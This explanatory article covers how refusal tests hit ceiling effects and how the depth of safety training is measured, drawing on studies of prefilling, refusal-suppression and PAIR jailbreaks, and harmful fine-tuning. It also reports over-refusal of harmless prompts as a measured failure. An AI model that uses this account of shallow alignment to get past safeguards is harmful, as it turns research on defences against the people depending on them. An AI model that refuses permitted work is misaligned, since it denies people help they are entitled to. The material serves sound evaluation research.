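# Ceiling effects in direct refusal tests, and how to measure the depth of safety training

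## What does a direct refusal test measure, and what is meant by depth?

A direct refusal test measures how often a language model declines harmful requests that a user states plainly. The tester gives the model each request on a list, without disguising it or using an attack, and counts the refusals. Developers and researchers use the test to check safety training, which follows pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

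Two models can get the same score on a direct refusal test after very different amounts of safety training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7B on 22,500 examples and another on 65,600, then gave both the same 100 harmful requests. Neither copy gave an answer that counted as harmful, so both got a perfect score. Models that tie in this way can still differ on other tests.

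### How a model comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

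The tester has to decide how the software picks each token. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can flatten or sharpen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request gives the same answer every time. Suppose that, for some request, the token that opens a refusal has probability 0.6 and the token that opens a harmful answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding will always produce the refusal, while sampling will produce the harmful opening about four times in ten.

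The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, an objective that has nothing to do with refusing. Fine-tuning, which includes safety training, then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

One way to train a model to refuse is to collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model to make the tokens of that refusal more probable. The other way uses comparisons or scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as a reward for answers that the first model generates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Perin and colleagues used, trains the model directly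 on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without a reward model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as a mixture of demonstrations and preference training.

### The parts of a direct refusal test

A test starts from a list of prompts. Five lists come up again and again:

- AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 prompts that a language model wrote. It is repetitive: Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions.
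- HEx-PHI has 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. It comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*.
- Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gathered 510 harmful behaviours. Only 200 are self-contained requests of the AdvBench kind. The others ask for copyrighted text or come with a supporting passage or an image.
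- Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, matched 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless half exposes a model that gets a perfect score by refusing everything.
- StrongREJECT has 313 prompts. Souly and colleagues kept a prompt only if the major providers' latest models refused it and if a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

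One newer list, *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), focuses on questions whose harm is beyond dispute, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons.

The tester next generates answers, usually one per prompt. Mazeika and colleagues use greedy decoding to save computation. They fix the length at 512 tokens because an answer's length can strongly affect the verdict when the judge looks for particular phrases. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and comes before the user's message, also affects the score, so a careful tester keeps it constant.

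A judge then classifies each answer. The simplest kind looks for keywords. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a refusal when the first 20 characters of the output contain one of a dozen phrases such as "sorry", "i cannot" or "as an ai". Another kind is a classifier, a smaller model trained for this one decision, like the one that comes with HarmBench. Many researchers now use a general language model instead. For HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues give GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a set of scoring rules, and GPT-4 returns a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Only answers that score 5 count towards the harmfulness rate.

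Perin and colleagues used that procedure with the first 100 AdvBench prompts, the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge, and greedy decoding, which picks the model's most likely token at each step. Their result of zero means that none of the 100 answers scored 5. An answer that scored 4 would have counted the same as a flat refusal.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The last step is a percentage. For n prompts, with J equal to 1 if the judge finds answer yᵢ to request qᵢ harmful and to 0 if not, the harmful-answer rate is

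(1/n) × [J(q₁, y₁) + J(q₂, y₂) + … + J(qₙ, yₙ)].

When somebody attacks the model, for instance by disguising the requests, researchers call the same fraction the attack success rate (ASR). Many papers also use ASR when there is no attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that ASR depends on the judge, the attack's settings and the model's decoding settings, so two ASRs are comparable only if all three match.

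Refusal rate and ASR usually add up to about 100 percent, so a model that refuses 98 prompts in 100 will have an ASR of about 2 percent. This relationship doesn't hold for answers that neither refuse nor help. Nguyen and colleagues found a model that, given a harmful request in a little-used language, only translated the request back into English. A keyword judge counts such a reply as a successful attack because it contains no apology, even though it gives the attacker no new information.

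The StrongREJECT score deals with these empty answers directly:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent reply scores close to zero even though it contains no refusal.

Judges can also undercount refusals in models that decline politely. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier sorted replies into refusing, hedging or engaging. Some of Anthropic's models directed users to support services and gave no harmful help, but the classifier labelled these replies as engaging. The opposite mistake occurs when a model apologises and then complies, because a keyword judge that reads only the opening will record a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues therefore include such answers in their checks on judges.

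For some recent models, the gap is intentional. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking to give safe and useful answers, whether or not they are refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this method safe completion. A lower refusal rate in such a model does not necessarily mean more harm, so reporting both refusal and harm is safer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this by running two judges over the same answers, one for unsafe content and one for refusal.

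### Dose and ceiling

A model's dose is the amount of safety training it receives, which can be counted in examples, training steps or compute. Perin and colleagues trained each copy on its examples three times in batches of 128, which is about 530 weight updates for the smaller dose and 1,540 for the larger.

In a dose-response study, an experimenter trains otherwise identical models on different doses and compares some outcome. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) contains a simple example, with models trained on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples in the same set-up. Comparing models from different companies can't replace such a study, because those models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

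Such a study needs an outcome that can still change when the dose changes. If you give a class of fifteen-year-olds twenty sums like 3 + 4, nearly all of them will get twenty right, whether they revised for a month or not at all. The marking is accurate, but the exam is too easy to rank the class. This is a ceiling effect, where a test can't separate subjects because nearly all of them score at the top. When the outcome is ASR, the same effect appears as a floor at zero.

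Direct refusal tests are easy partly by design. The StrongREJECT prompts had to be ones that leading models already refused, so those models started at the ceiling. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced another set, DirectHarm4, with 400 requests that use no tricks, and described safe answers to them as a minimal requirement. Such a requirement makes sense for a test meant to catch failures, but it is a poor basis for grading the models that pass.

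Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, call a test set saturated when almost every model passes almost every item. They add that saturation depends on which models are tested, so a set that no longer separates strong models may still separate weaker ones. In a dose-response study, the same prompts could therefore be informative at very small doses and useless at larger ones.

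### Four meanings of depth

To separate models at the ceiling, a test has to make refusing harder and see when it fails. Depth, in the broadest sense, is how much must be done to a model before its refusals fail. But researchers have used "deep" and "shallow" for more than one kind of intervention. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites fine-tuning experiments, depth probes and studies of internal representations as evidence for a single "shallow alignment hypothesis". These are different kinds of measurement, so it helps to treat them separately.

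Depth can refer to position within an answer. Qi and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, and deep if the model can recover after a harmful beginning. In their extreme case, training reduces the probability of h₁, the first token of a harmful answer h, to 0 given the prompt x, but leaves the probability of the rest, given x and h₁, at 1. The probability of h is the product of these two, which is 0, so the model never produces h by itself. If someone else supplies h₁, however, the model completes h with certainty. Prefilling tests this kind of depth by supplying the first tokens of an answer and letting the model continue. Plotting the refusal rate against the number of harmful tokens supplied gives a prefill depth curve.

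A different question is how well refusal survives changes to the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. *TamperBench* (2026) calls a model's ability to keep refusing after such changes tamper resistance. Perin and colleagues call the same property robustness, and they include fine-tuning on harmless material, such as school mathematics, that is not intended to remove refusals. One natural unit is steps to threshold, the number of fine-tuning steps after which the harmful-answer rate first reaches a chosen level.

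Depth can also mean how much search a model's refusal withstands. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and looks for an input that produces a harmful answer, or simply resamples until one appears. The attack budget limits how many attempts, queries, hours or units of compute the attacker may use. A simple measure is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A more demanding measure is the success of an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against the particular model or defence. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

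Finally, refusal may cover many or few ways of wording a request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) grouped prompts with the same intent and looked for cases in which a model accepts one phrasing and rejects a close paraphrase. Their prompts were harmless, so the failures they looked for were needless refusals, but one can test harmful requests the same way. This overlaps with search, since an attacker may also try new wordings, but here the tester fixes a set of ordinary paraphrases in advance and does not steer them towards failure.

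A model can be strong on one of these four properties and weak on another. The extreme model that Qi and colleagues describe would withstand unlimited resampling, because a token with probability zero is never sampled, but would fail after a single supplied token. If a developer trained refusals only in English, the model could refuse in thousands of English samples but comply on the first try in another language. Training a model to refuse from any point in an answer does not by itself make its weights harder to change. Weaknesses in these properties may still have a common cause. Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that prefilling, optimised attacks, repeated sampling and fine-tuning all work partly because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. Testing this empirical claim requires measuring the properties separately.

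## How little safety training brings refusal close to 100 percent, and why so little?

Other experiments suggest that both amounts of safety training Perin and colleagues compared were far above the point where scores on a direct refusal test stop changing. Most of the change in scores comes within the first thousand safety examples, and in one experiment fifty were enough.

### Small doses and plain requests

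Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. They trained three pretrained models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on every mixture. The safety examples increased the total amount of training by at most a tenth, so differences between versions of the same model come from the safety examples and not from longer training.

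When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. For the full comparison, they used a classifier that rates the harm in an answer from 0 to 4. The mean rating began to fall at 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. Even 500 safety examples make up only about 2.4 percent of the training mixture. Adding safety examples hardly changed scores on general benchmarks.

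Adding safety examples can still affect needless refusals after most of the fall in harmful answers is over. Bianchi and colleagues also tested their models on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble harmful ones. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of these prompts as dangerous.

All of these tests were direct. Bianchi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks and expected expert attackers to get through. Even the grammar of a request mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained on instructions did.

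In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported a similar experiment with much more safety data. It kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 0.1 million safety samples. The smallest non-zero amount, roughly 1,000 samples, was already as large as the one at which Bianchi and colleagues had seen most of their drop. The test was also harder, because Meta's annotators had written adversarial prompts that used role play, false premises and misspellings.

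Meta gave every answer a graded score with a safety reward model, instead of counting refusals, and looked at the whole distribution of scores. With more safety training, the mean rose and the left tail, which holds the most unsafe answers, gradually disappeared. A pass rate can hide this kind of improvement because it counts an answer that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. However, Meta also used its safety reward model to train the released chat models, so a high score partly measures agreement with Meta's own training target.

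Meta noticed early on that models learn quickly from safe demonstrations, and it switched entirely to RLHF after collecting only a few thousand. It also counted the prompts each human tester found per hour that made the model break the rules. For the 7B model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, so the model was still improving by this measure of attacker effort.

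OpenAI found much the same in 2024. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a baseline in which human-written safety data made up about 3 percent of the demonstrations and 1 percent of the comparisons. On an internal test, 99 percent of its answers were free of disallowed content, and human evaluators found no disallowed content. A model trained only to be helpful scored 87 percent on the internal test and 94 percent in the human evaluation, so safety training could raise the human evaluation score by only about six points. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data had taught this model to be polite, which may go together with being safe.

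The same baseline complied with only 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 98 percent for the helpful-only model. An earlier training run got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced the excessive refusals to the comparison data, which contained too few refusals that annotators had ranked low. They had to fix the data before they could use the baseline.

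### Fifty examples

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Training it on 1,000 harmless science and mathematics problems raised its harmful-answer rate on the StrongREJECT prompts from under 5 percent to 80.2 percent. When they repeated the training with 50 safety examples mixed in, each of which reasoned about a usage policy before refusing, the rate was 4.9 percent. The test was strict, since the judge graded answers from 1 to 5 and any score above 1 counted as harmful.

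The model had less to learn from these fifty examples than from those of Bianchi and colleagues. Qwen's developers had already trained the model to refuse, so the examples only had to preserve that behaviour through the reasoning training. They also did not have to teach the model which requests were harmful. Yong and Bach asked several reasoning models, including some that answered most of the StrongREJECT prompts, to classify those prompts, and the models labelled 95 to 99 percent as unsafe.

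Under attack, the model with 50 safety examples did worse than on plain requests but far better than the model without them:

| Test | No safety examples | 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Request moved into the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Prefilling | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests | 90.7% | 19.7% |

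A tiny amount of safety training can therefore make a model a good deal more robust to attacks, as well as teach it to refuse plain requests. But the attacks succeeded three to four times as often as the plain requests, and the direct test does not measure this difference.

Training on twenty times as many examples of the same kind made little difference to how often models gave harmful answers. Yong and Bach took their fifty examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000. In a comparison on Llama models, the model trained on fifty examples had a harmful-answer rate of 8.1 percent on plain requests and 24.6 percent on WildJailbreak, while a model trained on all of STAR-1 scored 7.8 and 21.4 percent. With 313 plain requests, the 0.3-point difference is a single answer. The two models also differ in the order of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Yong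 and Bach conclude that safety data needs adversarial prompts, because plain ones alone leave models vulnerable to adversarial requests.

### Larger doses, tested under attack

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) covers the widest range of safety training, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained by DPO on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of answers. Before this extra training, the model answered 6.1 percent of plain StrongREJECT requests harmfully, so a direct test could show an improvement of only about six points. Two larger models in the same paper, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, started at 1.9 and 0.3 percent.

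Guan and colleagues therefore ran their sweep under a fixed attack called refusal suppression, a prompt meant to keep the model from refusing in its usual way. The untreated 1.5B model had an ASR of 34.9 percent under this attack, which left far more room for improvement. They used the original dataset, which includes some pairs whose answers are both safe or both unsafe, and a filtered set in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer.

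| Preference pairs | ASR, original set | ASR, filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

With the original data, the ASR was still falling at the largest dose. The filtered data took far fewer examples to lower it, and 5,406 filtered pairs did better than all 63,094 original ones. The number of examples is a poor measure of dose unless the examples are of the same kind. The filtered column also reaches a floor at 0.3 percent, about one answer in 313, which shows that a fixed attack can become too easy, just as a direct test can.

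The model trained on 5,406 filtered pairs gave no harmful answers to plain requests. It also refused 69 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 48 percent before the extra training. Part of its robustness may come from being more likely to refuse in general.

The small doses in the top rows of the table may have failed because the model had hardly trained, rather than because 100 pairs contain too little information. Guan and colleagues went through each dataset twice in batches of 256 pairs, so a dose of 100 pairs allowed at most two updates to the weights, while the largest dose allowed about 490. They acknowledge that larger doses brought more optimisation steps, and they present the sweep as a test of fixed recipes.

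Robustness may sometimes need only hundreds of examples, as plain refusals do, rather than tens of thousands. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built ReSA, a dataset of 80,426 examples that teaches a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final part. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples and tested it without an attack and under three jailbreaks. With 500 examples, the model performed about as well as with the full set.

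This is an early plateau on adversarial tests, so it counts against the tidy story. But there are a few reasons to think that the small dose was not as small as it looks, or that the test missed some of the benefit of the larger one:

- Cao and colleagues went through the small subsets 15 times and the full set only twice. Counted in examples shown to the model, the comparison is 7,500 against about 161,000, a ratio of 21 and not 161.
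- Nearly two thirds of ReSA consists of adversarial prompts. A random 500 would include about 140 disguised harmful requests and 180 harmless requests in similar disguises, whereas the fifty examples of Yong and Bach contained only plain harmful requests.
- To save time, Cao and colleagues left out of the sweep the attacks that adjust to the model under test. One of these is PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. Even after training on the full set, the Qwen model gave safe answers to only 72 percent of PAIR's requests, compared with 98 percent for DeepInception, a jailbreak in the sweep that uses nested fiction. The larger dose might still have helped against PAIR.

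In the paper's results, the direct test did not detect the improvement from ReSA training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 98.72 percent of plain requests before the training, according to the HarmBench classifier, and to the same share after training on all 80,426 examples. Against the PAIR attack, the share of safe answers rose from 58 to 90 percent.

### Why a refusal opening is enough

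So why does direct refusal need so few examples? Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that making a harmful opening unlikely is enough. Let a be the chance that the model opens an answer harmfully, and b the chance that it carries on harmfully once it has done so. If we ignore the rare answers that begin with a refusal and then comply,

harmful-answer rate = a × b.

Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0.98, so the model answers about 69 percent of harmful requests. If training reduces a to 0.01 and leaves b unchanged, the rate falls to just under 1 percent, so the model refuses almost all of them on a direct test.

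The shortcut also works only if the model writes something safe after a refusal opening. Qi and colleagues tested this on pretrained models with no safety training. Without a forced opening, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1 percent. For Google's Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Shorter openings lowered the rate less, to about 14 percent in both models with "I apologize" alone.

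These models still had their pretrained weights, so everything they wrote after the forced phrase came from pretraining. In books and on the internet, people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do the thing, so a model trained to predict such text will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training therefore only needs to make a few opening tokens much more likely when a request is harmful, rather than teach the model how to write a refusal. The classification results of Yong and Bach suggest that models can often identify harmful requests.

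The finished chat models tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

### Where safety training changes the probabilities

The forced-opening experiment shows that the shortcut would work, but not that real safety training takes it. For that, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At a given position, let P(v) be the chat model's probability for token v and Q(v) the base model's. Then

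KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log[P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they disagree.

In an invented example, only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer. The base model gives the harmful one a probability of 0.70 and the refusal 0.30, while the chat model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.14. Later in the answer, the base model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.90 and the chat model gives it 0.88. The divergence there is about 0.002, so safety training has barely changed the model's predictions at this position.

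To compare the chat and base models on harmful text, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They fed each harmful answer to both models and calculated the divergence between their predictions at every token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next word much as a model without safety training would.

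This is good evidence that training mainly changed the opening of these two models' answers. It is weaker evidence about how the models will behave, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that matter for safety from changes of tone, and small shifts can add up over a long answer. A prefill depth curve tests the behaviour directly. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

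### Why the training signal fades

Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to go beyond the opening. Take demonstrations first. If r is the refusal that the model should learn to give to request x, training minimises

−log P(r₁ | x) − log P(r₂ | x, r₁) − log P(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) − …

Each term shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. The term is 1.2 for a token with probability 0.30 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. The later terms are small from the start because the pretrained model already predicts how a refusal continues. Once the first few hundred examples have taught the model the opening, further examples of the same kind change it little.

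Every term also depends on the request and some refusal text, but never on a half-written harmful answer, so b gets no direct training. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations would be unlikely to think of one that starts to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse.

Reinforcement learning also teaches the model little about b, but for a different reason. The model learns only from answers it generates itself, so it must open one harmfully before it can learn anything about b. As it gets better at opening with a refusal, training has fewer chances to penalise harmful continuations. If a is 0.01, about 100 of every 10,000 answers to harmful requests open harmfully, and if a is 0.0001, only about one does. Lowering b also gains little when a is this small. In the example above, with a at 0.01, reducing b to zero would improve the harmful-answer rate by less than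 one percentage point, or about three answers on StrongREJECT.

DPO is a partial exception. Each pair can include a complete harmful answer as the one to avoid, so training does reach that answer's later tokens. But DPO compares the total probabilities of the two answers, and a large drop at the first harmful token can produce most of the required difference. Once the gap is wide, the pair has little further effect. This may help explain the results of Guan and colleagues, whose filtered pairs always contained an unsafe answer to push down, unlike pairs of two safe answers.

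For a harmful request, a ReSA training example contains a summary of the harmful answer, followed by a safety check and a refusal. The model thus practises refusing after harmful content has already appeared, which ordinary demonstrations don't include. In the same paper, a Llama model trained on 262,000 conventional examples from WildJailbreak gave safe answers to 33 percent of PAIR's requests, according to the classifier Llama Guard, while the full ReSA model reached 70 percent. A version of ReSA built from 63,000 WildJailbreak examples alone also beat the conventional model on several jailbreaks, so the extra attack types in the full dataset can't fully explain the improvement. Cao and colleagues offer another explanation, that a disguised request is easier to recognise as harmful once the model has drafted a reply. Both effects could contribute, and either would make 500 ReSA examples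 more effective than 500 plain refusals.

Reasoning models also complicate the account, because their first tokens begin a chain of thought rather than an answer. When the model that Yong and Bach trained with fifty safety examples gave a safe final answer, its reasoning still included an attempt to justify helping about 37 percent of the time, for instance by assuming that the user had a good motive. A refusal from such a model can depend on text hundreds of tokens into the output, which a test of only the opening tokens would miss.

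## What can a score near the ceiling tell us, and what can it not?

If a model refuses all 300 requests on a list, it probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of requests like these. But rates of 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent would most likely both produce a perfect score, so a tester would need more prompts to tell them apart.

### Why an easy prompt carries little information

Psychometricians, who study tests of human abilities, treat a person's ability as a hidden number and link it to the chance of a correct answer through an S-shaped curve. This approach is called item response theory, and researchers now apply it to language models. For refusal, the version with two parameters per prompt is

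P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the model refuses a particular prompt, and θ is the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model refuses the prompt half the time. The discrimination a sets how steeply P rises around that point. P cannot exceed 1, even though safety training can keep raising θ.

The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), so near the top a large change in θ hardly changes P. A single verdict, refused or not, also varies by chance, with variance P(1 − P). The information that one verdict carries about θ is the squared slope divided by this variance:

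information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

At P = 0.5 this equals 0.25a², and at P = 0.99 it equals 0.0099a², about 25 times less. The next table shows, for a = 1, how many easy prompts are needed to match 300 prompts that the model refuses half the time.

| Probability of refusal | Information per prompt | Prompts needed to match 300 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 830 |
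| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7,600 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 75,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 7.5 million |

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an introduction to the method, calls an item useless if every model passes it. There is also no finite best estimate of θ for a model with a perfect record, because a higher θ always makes that record more likely.

### What zero failures in 300 can establish

Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to a harmful request with probability 0.001 each time, and model B with probability 0.00001. For simplicity, assume these probabilities are the same for every prompt. On the θ scale, with a = 1, the models are 4.6 units apart, which is as large as the gap between a model that refuses half of all requests and one that refuses 99 percent.

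If we sample one answer from each model to each of 300 prompts, A has a 74 percent chance of showing no failures (0.999³⁰⁰), and B has a 99.7 percent chance (0.99999³⁰⁰). If you thought beforehand that a model was equally likely to be A or B, a perfect score should raise your probability that it is B only from 50 to 57 percent.

After a perfect score on n prompts, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value p at which zero failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 prompts the limit is 1 percent, which is ten times A's true rate and a thousand times B's. The same rule gives the number of trials needed to see at least one failure with 95 percent probability, which is about 3,000 for A and 300,000 for B.

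Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds a more general argument on this rule. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at rate p, or at some lower rate rp. If n independent trials produce no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

Suppose the tester wants this factor to be τ or less and can run at most N trials. Kaur proves that some number of clean trials within that limit is enough for any rate above −ln τ / [N(1 − r)], but that no number within it is enough for a rate below that boundary, however varied the prompts are. If the limit is 100,000 trials and the tester only wants to halve the odds of a given rate against half that rate, the boundary is about 0.0014 percent. B's rate is lower, so even 100,000 clean answers would not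 halve the odds that a model fails at B's rate rather than at half of it.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the proof assumes independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. It is still a useful correction in both directions, because a perfect score can be strong evidence about common failures. A model that failed 1 percent of the time would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure only about once in 200 runs. For distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.5 percent rate, a clean run of 520 is stronger evidence than a single failure. The single failure also favours the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. When a failure rate is compared with half that rate, a single failure is more informative than a clean run if the higher rate is below roughly 0.13 percent.

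Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent. A list of prompts can be long enough to show that two models each fail less than 1 percent of the time, but far too short to show which fails less often.

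These limits also apply only to requests like those on the list. Adding any number of prompts in the same style would not show how the model treats other kinds of requests.

### Judge errors and greedy decoding

So far the calculations have assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. If the judge flags a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the test reports

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

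If s is 90 percent and f is only 1 percent, the observed rate is 1.09 percent for A and 1.00 percent for B. On 300 prompts, that means an average of 3.3 flagged answers for A and 3.0 for B. The models' true rates differ by a factor of a hundred, but their observed rates are almost the same because nearly all the flagged answers are false alarms.

Some judges are much worse. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their jailbreak judge answers to plain, harmless requests, where every positive verdict was a mistake. The judge flagged 61 to 70 percent of the answers, depending on which model wrote them. It was detecting whether a model had complied, whether or not the request was harmful, and the researchers decided not to report attack success rates.

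Errors can also produce a false ceiling. Zhang and colleagues found twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. They suspect this is no coincidence, because a broken safety test tends to return "no attack succeeded", and few people look for a bug when the result is good. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to produce the harmful output. In a dose-response study, the version with no safety training can serve as this control. If that version also scores close to 100 percent, the test can't measure the effect of the training.

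Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which hides small probabilities, so A and B will both refuse every prompt, however long the list is. The rule of three then gives an upper bound only on the share of prompts for which the greedy answer is harmful. That share can be far lower than the rate of harmful answers users get when answers are sampled. Repeating a prompt doesn't add a trial, since the answer should be the same.

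In practice, repeated runs with greedy decoding often don't give exactly the same answers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated such runs, only 12 to 58 percent of the answers matched exactly, and 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts changed. The prompts had been grouped differently for processing, which altered the rounding in the calculations. The changes mostly cancelled out in the totals, but the share of verdicts that changed was still at least ten times A's failure rate.

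### The HELM Safety audit

A study of 81 models by Stewart and colleagues shows how often scores on real tests reach the ceiling. It used HELM Safety, a suite run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which combines five datasets, four of which concern refusing harmful requests. The researchers checked whether those four measure a single attribute, which they call harmful refusal. GPT-4o and a Llama model had graded every answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave the top grade.

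On three of the datasets (SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with an average of 0.67, separated the models. HELM sends the HarmBench requests directly, without the attacks the benchmark was designed for, so this is also a direct refusal test.

Stewart and colleagues then fitted item response models to the HarmBench verdicts. They held out a fifth of the verdicts and scored predictions of them by log-loss, a penalty that is larger when the prediction gave the actual verdict a lower probability. With one hidden tendency per language model, the best version had a log-loss of 0.322. With three tendencies, one each for plain requests, requests with a supporting passage, and requests for copyrighted text, the log-loss fell to 0.258.

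Copyright explains part of this, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends on what it memorised as well as on whether it refuses. But when the researchers removed the copyright items, two tendencies still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better), and did so in all five random splits of the data. They take this as a sign of remaining structure, not as proof of two distinct attributes.

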